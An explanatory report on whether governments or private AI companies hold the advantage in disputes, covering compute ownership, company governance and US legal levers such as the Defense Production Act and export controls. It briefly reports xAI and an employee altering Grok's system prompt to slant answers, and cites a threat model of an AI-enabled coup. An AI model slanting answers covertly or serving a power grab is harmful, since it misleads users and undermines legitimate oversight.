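# States and Wealthy Private Owners of AI: Who Holds the Decisive Advantage, and How Weapons and Infrastructure Affect It

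## What does it mean to hold the advantage in AI-enabled power?

A state or a private owner of artificial intelligence (AI) holds the advantage over the other if it can get its way when the two disagree. States make the law and command the police and the armed forces. A few companies, and the people who control them, own most of the strongest AI systems and the computers those systems run on. Governments use these systems for intelligence analysis, military planning and office work, so each side has something the other wants.

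Private money drives AI, unlike nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, which grew out of publicly funded discoveries. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the US government's spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private AI investment in the country at more than $109 billion in 2024. These figures cover different years and kinds of spending, and adding military research would narrow the gap but hardly close it.

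*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. A decisive advantage is a stricter standard, which requires that a party can get its way in a dispute, with losses it can bear, whatever the other side does. A government that can ruin a company only by crippling its own intelligence service has power over that company in Weber's sense but may lack a decisive advantage.

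### The state and legitimate force

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by its means because he thought its aims could not identify it. The state is the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Anyone else may use force there only as far as the state permits. A company's armed guards do not breach the monopoly, since they carry weapons with the state's permission, which it can withdraw. The claim must also succeed in practice, so a government whose orders nobody enforces in some province has lost the monopoly there, even if it remains the lawful government.

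Weber called force "legitimate" when people consider it rightful. Many philosophers instead use the word for power that is morally justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the first, descriptive concept from the second, normative one. The descriptive concept is the useful one for predicting who will win a dispute, because soldiers and judges act on what they believe. Weber named three grounds for believing that force is legitimate: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and trust in the legality of the rules. He also thought people behave more consistently when they believe in an order than when they act from self-interest or habit. A state seen as legitimate therefore needs much less force to make people comply, and most pay their taxes without armed enforcement.

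The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their beliefs, and that merely believing it is legitimate is not enough. The difference shows in a crisis, when an official may accept the government in general but still refuse an order that breaks the rules that made the government acceptable.

### Why weapons are not enough

Hume pointed out in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have the greater force on their side, so rulers must rely on opinion. Even a Roman emperor who ruled his subjects by fear had to persuade his own guards. Weber described the same dependence in more practical terms, writing that a ruler needs an obedient staff and the material goods that violence requires. The staff obey partly out of belief and partly for pay and honour, which they fear losing.

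Coercion takes information as well as money, because the police have to know whom to arrest and where to find them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in a passage reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and a network of informers. She allowed one possible exception, an army of robot soldiers.

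Weber also asked who owns the means of war and administration. In some older political orders the ruler's staff owned them, and the ruler had to share power with that staff. The modern state arose as monarchs took those means from their private owners. Commercial AI partly reverses this. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the US Defense Department used Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The department was using a privately owned tool to carry out functions of the state. The parallel with the old aristocracy is limited, since nobles often had troops and an AI company has none.

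### Models, compute and data centres

An AI model is a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each part of a network affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. A frontier model is among the most capable yet built.

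Compute means the specialised chips that do this work and the data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings that house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model also takes compute, and more of it when the model reasons at length before answering. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent computing time from cloud providers, which own large data centres.

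Most customers never possess the frontier model they use. They send requests over the internet to a model running on machines that the developer or a cloud provider operates. Whoever operates those machines can refuse a request, alter the answer, or record both.

An AI company has to notice a user through monitoring before it can turn that user away. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had found and removed. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the records help the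 company study and block attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

Alteration is harder for a customer to see. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under the different system prompts (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation) that xAI had used over time. The Decoder reported in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* that the July instructions moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no verdict in May but named the left in July, under an instruction to be "politically incorrect". A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. xAI could shift the answers by changing a few lines of text, without training a new model.

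All of this depends on who runs the model, who is not always its developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A government can also run a closed model on its own secure systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had told a US appeals court it has no view into Claude, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon has deployed it. AFP's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says* covered an earlier filing in which government lawyers had argued that the company might disable the model, or alter its behaviour beforehand, if it felt that a customer was crossing its "red lines". The two accounts contradict each other on whether Anthropic can disable a running copy, but both could be right about alteration, since a developer that cannot reach the copy in use can still change the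 next version before delivering it. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, though testers may miss a change they are not looking for.

### Institutions and the people who head them

A state is an institution made up of offices, laws and staff, and a president is a person who holds one of those offices for a time. Institutional power belongs to the office and passes to the next holder, while personal power, such as private wealth or the devotion of followers, stays with the individual. Weber's account of why people obey helps to tell the two apart. People who trust in legality obey the office, while people devoted to a leader obey that person. Weber's model civil servant carries out even an order she thinks wrong if her superiors insist on it.

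Government offices can also disagree with one another, and a president who wants to punish a company needs officials to carry out the punishment and courts to let it stand. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that an appeals court in Washington had ruled two to one for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Weeks earlier, in a separate case under a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally.

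In companies, too, the owner of a model does not always control it. Some changes to Grok followed Musk's public complaints about its answers, which suggests that he personally controls it. But in May 2025, according to The Decoder, a single employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. That employee, who was not acting for the company, briefly controlled the model.

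A contest between "the state" and "an AI company" may be between institutions, as when a ministry and a supplier argue over a contract, or between two powerful individuals who each use an institution against the other. These two kinds of contest can have different results. For example, if a head of government pressed a company into spying on his rivals, he would gain power, but the state as an institution would probably lose some, because its officials and citizens would have less reason to think its orders legitimate.

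### Five kinds of dispute

Who is ahead also depends on what the two sides are fighting over. Five kinds of dispute cover most of the ground.

- The state orders a company to stop. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company disagreed with the order and complied, disabling both models for every customer.
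- The state demands a service that the company refuses. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recounts that Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the president then told federal agencies to stop using its products.
- A company withdraws a service from the state. In 2018 Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested.
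- Owners try to shape the law. Singh and Reuel cite the part that OpenAI and Microsoft played in negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and add that a company can deter strict rules by threatening to move elsewhere.
- A group tries to replace the government. The example is still hypothetical: MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn of an AI-enabled coup, in which AI does the work that once required a coalition of human supporters.

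One side can hold some of these advantages and lack others because they depend on different resources. A company can obey an order to stop a service by doing nothing, and officials can check from outside whether the service is still running. But if the state demands a service, the company has to do skilled work, and officials cannot easily tell whether reluctant engineers are doing it well. The state can punish a company for refusing, as the Pentagon did, and still not get the service it demanded.

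The harm a company can do to a state by withdrawing its services depends largely on the state. Segal thinks that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The US government can turn to several frontier AI companies on its own territory, while most governments have none. Money and expertise matter more in lawmaking, which is slow and offers few occasions to use force effectively, and Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. A company that tried to replace the government would face the problem of Hume's guards, because it might be able to disrupt half the offices in a capital and still have nobody to control the streets.

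### Comparing the two sides

We can compare these disputes by asking what each side can do to the other, how fast it can act, what it gives up by acting, and how long the other side needs to replace what it loses.

The harm from losing an AI supplier depends on how much warning the customer gets and how long a replacement takes. The order of 12 June took effect within hours. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would probably take at least three months, ASIS International estimated. Staff would have to rearrange the data they feed into the models, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies, and check that the substitutes performed as expected. The president gave most agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Fried, so an agency that needs three months to switch would have ample time. If the supplier cut it off overnight, the agency would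 go three months without the service.

Whether a side's threats are believable depends on how much it would harm itself by carrying them out. Segal notes that the Pentagon penalised Anthropic while Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran, so it acted against a supplier its own forces relied on. The person who decides may also not be the one who bears the harm. A minister can accept damage to a department he will soon leave, and a founder with a large fortune can accept losses that would frighten ordinary shareholders.

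Replacement time often favours the state because, under Weber's definition, only one state holds authority in a territory. A government with several suppliers can find another model, and a company that loses a government contract can look for other customers. But a company that loses the state's permission to operate has no other authority there to ask, so it would have to move abroad without its data centres. A government has much the same problem if it depends on a single supplier and no other offers a model of similar quality.

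## What do private owners of AI and compute control?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Google alone held the equivalent of around five million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies combined held just over 5% of the total. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad.

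Nobody publishes a full list of who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to work out how many chips the main makers have delivered, then divides them among the buyers. It converts the chips into H100 equivalents by comparing peak calculations per second, which is only a rough guide to performance in practice. It also counts chips on delivery, which can be months before they are in use.

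### The government share

These figures don't give a separate share for governments. Epoch AI counts the US national laboratories under "Other", with smaller cloud providers and businesses that buy their own chips. The best estimate of the public share is older and comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers about 500 AI machines, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine of its day, and draws on company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers, records of notable AI models and web searches. Companies' share of these machines' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%.

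The collection covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the proportions are broadly right, but Google publicises few of its machines and governments may keep some of theirs secret, so the true public share could be lower or higher. It is clearer that the public share has been falling, since Epoch AI calculates that public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year and private computing power 2.7-fold. If both rates continued, a public share of 20% would shrink to about 10% in two years.

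Companies may own computing projects that governments support. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of them.

The US government is building its own supercomputers. The largest planned for the Energy Department's laboratories is Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Solstice would equal roughly 230,000 H100s, based on the rate Epoch AI uses to convert similar chips. That is less than 5% of the computing power Google held at the end of 2025, and less than that of Colossus 1, a single data centre in Memphis that Musk's xAI has rented out to Anthropic.

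Other government supercomputers are smaller or still to come. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, opened in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has announced two more for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). On machines like these, the state can run models that no company can switch off from outside, but it still buys the hardware from private firms: AMD for Lux, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia for Mission and Vision.

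### Spending on the scale of a defence budget

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to company forecasts added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of this and Microsoft for about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for these two companies.

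The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025 and China spent an estimated $336 billion, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and military budgets. The four companies are investing more than twice what China spends on defence and about three-quarters of what the United States does. American military spending is rising again, and Congress has approved over $1 trillion for 2026, according to a SIPRI researcher quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

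A defence budget covers soldiers and fuel as well as equipment, while the companies' figure excludes wages but includes property that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 fell outside its cloud division.

Companies also have to fund their spending without the power to tax. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day after it reported its results. If investors and lenders became less willing to provide money, the private lead in new data centres could shrink even if no government acted.

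### Owners and tenants

The companies that make the best-known models often do not own the chips those models run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Use, in millions of H100s | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
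| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies, some of which compete with them. Anthropic rents from Google, which sells rival models, and has agreed to pay Musk's company, another competitor, up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. A cloud provider could halt a customer's service by cutting it off, though the provider would lose a lot of revenue and probably face a lawsuit. A government that wanted to stop OpenAI could therefore also pressure its cloud providers, such as Microsoft or Oracle.

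Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other companies' models and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In principle, a government that lost its AI supplier could rent some of that capacity and run a substitute. But it would be renting from the same few cloud providers in a tight market, where the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

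### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes how control of the company is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters put to shareholders, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through one special share, held by a company they own, so they could outvote an investor who bought every other share.

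The founders can keep this power without keeping most of their Anthropic stock. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not affect the special share. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the rules can be amended.

The trust may matter more than the founders' share in a dispute with a government. A company's board normally appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so the directors the trust elects could overrule a decision to refuse or comply with an official demand. The founders' share would normally matter if someone proposed to sell the company or rewrite its charter.

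One or two people control some other companies more directly. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg alone has a majority at Meta, so he can replace the whole board. Musk has a majority at SpaceX, which took over xAI. OpenAI has no controlling founder. Since it reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the hardware, have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

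Well under a hundred people have a formal say over the five developers in the table, counting every founder with special votes, every trustee and every director. Formal power can still fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Like the rulers Weber described, the directors depended on a willing staff. They had the legal right to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its engineers.

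### How long the lead might last

Private companies as a group are far ahead of governments, but none is far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI about nine months behind. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most computing power. Computing power is not the same as model quality, and the leading companies withhold some of their strongest models, but a customer who leaves one company can usually get a similar model from another. This does little to help a government if all the suppliers refuse the same request, whether by agreement or because their engineers share the same objections.

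Open-weight models also limit private control, since their developers cannot recall them. The best of these models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. A model that far behind may be good enough to sort documents or translate intercepted messages, but it may not find flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy fixes them.

Someone who downloads a model no longer depends on its developer but still depends on the owners of the hardware, because serving a large model to many people takes many chips. The supply of new open-weight models also depends on companies continuing to give them away. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so it is unclear how long Chinese developers can afford to release strong models for free. A US intelligence agency also might not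 trust a Chinese model with its work.

Falling prices weaken the owners' position each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. If only one company's model can do a task today, a dozen suppliers may be able to offer it in a year or two.

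The cost of staying at the front, by contrast, is rising. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every year, reaching $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. So companies keep their lead over governments in any particular ability only briefly, but they continue to lead in the newest abilities. A ministry that needs last year's abilities can change suppliers cheaply, but an army that must have the best model available has only a few companies to choose from.

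### Do technology companies rival states?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that a handful of technology companies had joined states as centres of power. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he pointed to the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their services, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used, while Congress and the courts had done nothing. Companies such as the East India Company had also influenced world politics, but in his view they worked in physical space and through governments, whereas the technology companies set the rules of a digital space they had created, in which people increasingly live.

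The example shows how quickly companies can act when the state leaves a decision to them, but not who would have won a dispute with the state, because no public authority ordered them to keep Trump or Parler online. Bremmer conceded that the companies' servers, staff and money are in territories that states control, and he thought it too soon to say the nation state was finished.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard international relations scholar, based his reply on that concession. In *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), a *Foreign Policy* article, he argued that states still control territory and force, which companies lack. For example, the police can enter a data centre, and its owner has no army to keep them out.

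Walt's argument applies better when a state orders a company to stop an activity than when it demands a service, because officers who occupy a data centre cannot train the next model in it. It also applies best to the state where the data centres are located. In the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Most governments could therefore seize very little, although they can still fine a foreign company or bar it from their markets.

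By 2025 Bremmer had come to think that the contest between governments and technology companies was the wrong thing to focus on. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he described the two as fusing. In the United States, some technology leaders had stopped trying to escape the state and begun trying to capture it. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and then received wide authority over the federal government while still running his own companies. In China, by contrast, technology firms served the goals of the Communist Party.

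Musk's authority was less secure than the word "fusion" suggests. He left the government at the end of May 2025, soon after the essay appeared, and his influence there had depended on a president who could withdraw it. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the idea that government and technology companies have merged into a single power, although a government can be close to some companies and hostile to others. Bremmer's essay shows that one very rich man gained great influence over a government for some months, but not that technology companies as a group can keep such influence when the president disagrees with them.

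The same essay describes Musk's refusal to extend the Starlink satellite network to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, a refusal that even the Pentagon could not reverse. This is better evidence of private power, because a state at war asked for a service and did not get it. But the state was Ukraine, which had no authority over SpaceX and no substitute ready. The episode does not show whether Washington could have compelled the company with a formal order.

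*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth 2025), an essay in the journal International Organization, attributes the companies' power to their control of AI's technical foundations: the chips, the computing power and the leading models. Weymouth calls this private authority infrastructural power, a term the sociologist Michael Mann used in 1984 for states' ability to organise society through their administration. In Weymouth's account, the companies have this power because others depend on them. For instance, Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics chips in data centres, and most AI developers write their programs for its software, CUDA, so a change in Nvidia's terms affects nearly the whole industry without a new law.

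Weymouth overstates his evidence when he calls the leading firms "digital warlords" that operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation. Much of his essay describes how governments have responded by limiting exports of advanced chips, banning foreign platforms and forming what he calls techno-blocs, alliances of states and selected companies that share control of important technology and shut others out. The firms also depend on governments for cheap energy, permits and access to markets. Many customers would suffer if a company with a large market share withdrew, but the company might not be able to afford to withdraw, and its home government might not let it.

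*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of the effects on human rights in the European Union, offers a more exact test. It argues that concentrated ownership is most dangerous when four conditions coincide: people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Concentration does not by itself violate anyone's rights, in Marciniak's view. He had citizens and workers in mind, but the test also suits governments. The Pentagon needed Claude, but it could expect to replace the model within months and could argue its case in court. A small country that runs its tax office on one foreign company's cloud might have neither a substitute nor a court whose orders the company would feel bound to obey.

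## What can a state do to an AI company that refuses it?

The US government can demand information from an AI company, stop buying from it, restrict its exports, put military orders ahead of its other customers, freeze its foreign dealings, bargain for shares in it or try to seize it. Officials need a legal basis for each action, because the company can ask a court to block an order without one. American law makes it fairly easy to stop a company from doing something and harder to make it do new work. Taking over a company is very hard unless Congress passes a new law.

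### Reporting duties and testing

The mildest measures make a company tell officials what it is doing. The US government can require this under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title VII of the Act allows the government to collect information. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that President Biden used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs, model weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a later president could restore the requirement with a new order, and companies would probably have weeks or months to comply. A court could strike out questions unrelated to national defence, but few companies would start a long lawsuit to avoid reporting.

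The US government relies on agreements with AI companies to test their models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements. A company that withdrew would break no law, but it would annoy a government that has harsher measures available.

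### Exclusion from contracts

The government can stop buying from the company, and its standard contracts let it cancel for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. It can also designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the company's products from specified government systems and can stop other contractors from using them in government work. Two federal laws allow this, one for sensitive military systems and one for the government as a whole, and a designation can take effect within days. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026.

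A court can strike down a designation that the law does not support or that punishes a company for its opinions, but it will not normally force an agency to buy from the company.

A company with enough private customers can survive exclusion by the state. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, a few months after its clash with the Pentagon. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might fail within a year.

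### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Officials can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 and could no longer sell its best AI chips to China without a licence.

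Courts have less power over this measure than over most others. The Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a company has to show that the order went beyond what the law allows or violated the Constitution. Most judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

Export controls can also affect a company's domestic business. The order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 restricted access by nationality, as export rules often do, but American customers lost access too. Officials can also grant a licence in exchange for something else. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) mentions that the government now takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales.

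### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the main law for compelling a company to work for the government. Rozenshtein distinguishes two powers it gives the president. Under the first, an AI company would have to answer the military's requests before those of other customers. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, including for software. The second lets the president allocate a company's services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary and make the company accept a contract. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it extends.

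A company's ability to refuse depends heavily on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. If the Pentagon demands a model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, the government can argue that the product is the same because the weights have not changed. The company can answer that it sells no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slightly stronger argument.

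An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. It would also raise the question of whether a developer's training choices count as speech protected by the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused the request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. But the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

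A priority order can work fast. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports that on 13 March 2026 the Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable to prioritise pipeline transport in California, and within days oil was flowing for the first time in over a decade. But Sable already had the pipeline and appears to have welcomed the order, since it argued in court that the order freed it from state law. An AI company ordered to retrain a model when it doesn't want to could take much longer to comply.

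Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier AI company, but its executives would not want to risk prison. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. He adds that the threat alone may be enough to make a company give in, because it cannot be sure of winning in court.

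Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The administration evidently still relied on at least part of it after that date, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October on a plan to use the Act's funding to raise fuel production.

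### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he declares a national emergency over a threat that comes at least partly from abroad. The order can take effect as soon as he signs it. An American AI company is not foreign property, but an order against its many foreign investors, customers and suppliers could cut off much of its money. Freezing property does not transfer it to the government, which can confiscate foreign property under this law only in connection with an armed attack or hostilities.

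Judges have blocked several uses of the Act. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, to take effect in 45 days. A federal judge suspended the ban on new downloads hours before it was due to start, because the Act does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are also informational materials. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had based on the Act.

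### Government stakes

No general law lets the president force a company to hand over shares, so he has to bargain for them. The model is the August 2025 deal in which the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that money was federal support that Intel was already expecting. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Trump told Fortune magazine that he had asked for 10% for free and, when Intel agreed at once, wished he had asked for more. Quartz (2026) valued the stake at more than $50 billion by May 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 private companies in which the administration holds some kind of ownership stake.

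On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over 50% of their stock as a one-time tax. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to ordinary Americans. Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, an idea he called a "partnership".

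OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been proposing his own plan, under which all leading US developers would give 5% of their shares to a common fund. The model was Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The Decoder calculated that OpenAI's 5% would be worth more than $40 billion and reported that the plan might need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the offer became public in July, days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. The timing makes the offer look like a payment for goodwill, but the talks had reportedly been going on for more than a year, so the delay cannot have been the original reason.

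Neither plan had produced a stake by 1 October 2026, when TIME published an interview with Trump. He said he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the White House had both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

Altman's plan would give the public money but little control, because a 5% shareholder can be outvoted on everything. The 50% stake Sanders proposes could give the public control of a company with ordinary shares, but it might not at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders would keep their special voting rights unless the law overrode them.

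A stake also gives the government a reason to protect the company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A government with a stake that large would lose money whenever it held back a profitable model. The company might therefore gain as much influence over the government as the government gained over it.

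### Seizure and the steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and a federal judge ruled for them three weeks later. On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, the Supreme Court agreed, holding by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president the power to seize the mills.

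Judges now use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as the standard test. A president's legal position is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, less secure when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, so Truman was in the weakest position.

A president who seized an AI company today might be acting against the will of Congress. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A judge could take this as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to keep the power. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders.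 But it covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether a model running on rented computers would count as either.

Congress could pass a law authorising the seizure of AI companies, and *Youngstown* would then be no obstacle. The Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which usually means market value. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when its 5% proposal became public. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about nine-tenths of what the United States spent on its military in 2025. The owners could dispute the price but probably could not stop the seizure, because courts normally let an authorised taking go ahead if the owner can sue for payment afterwards.

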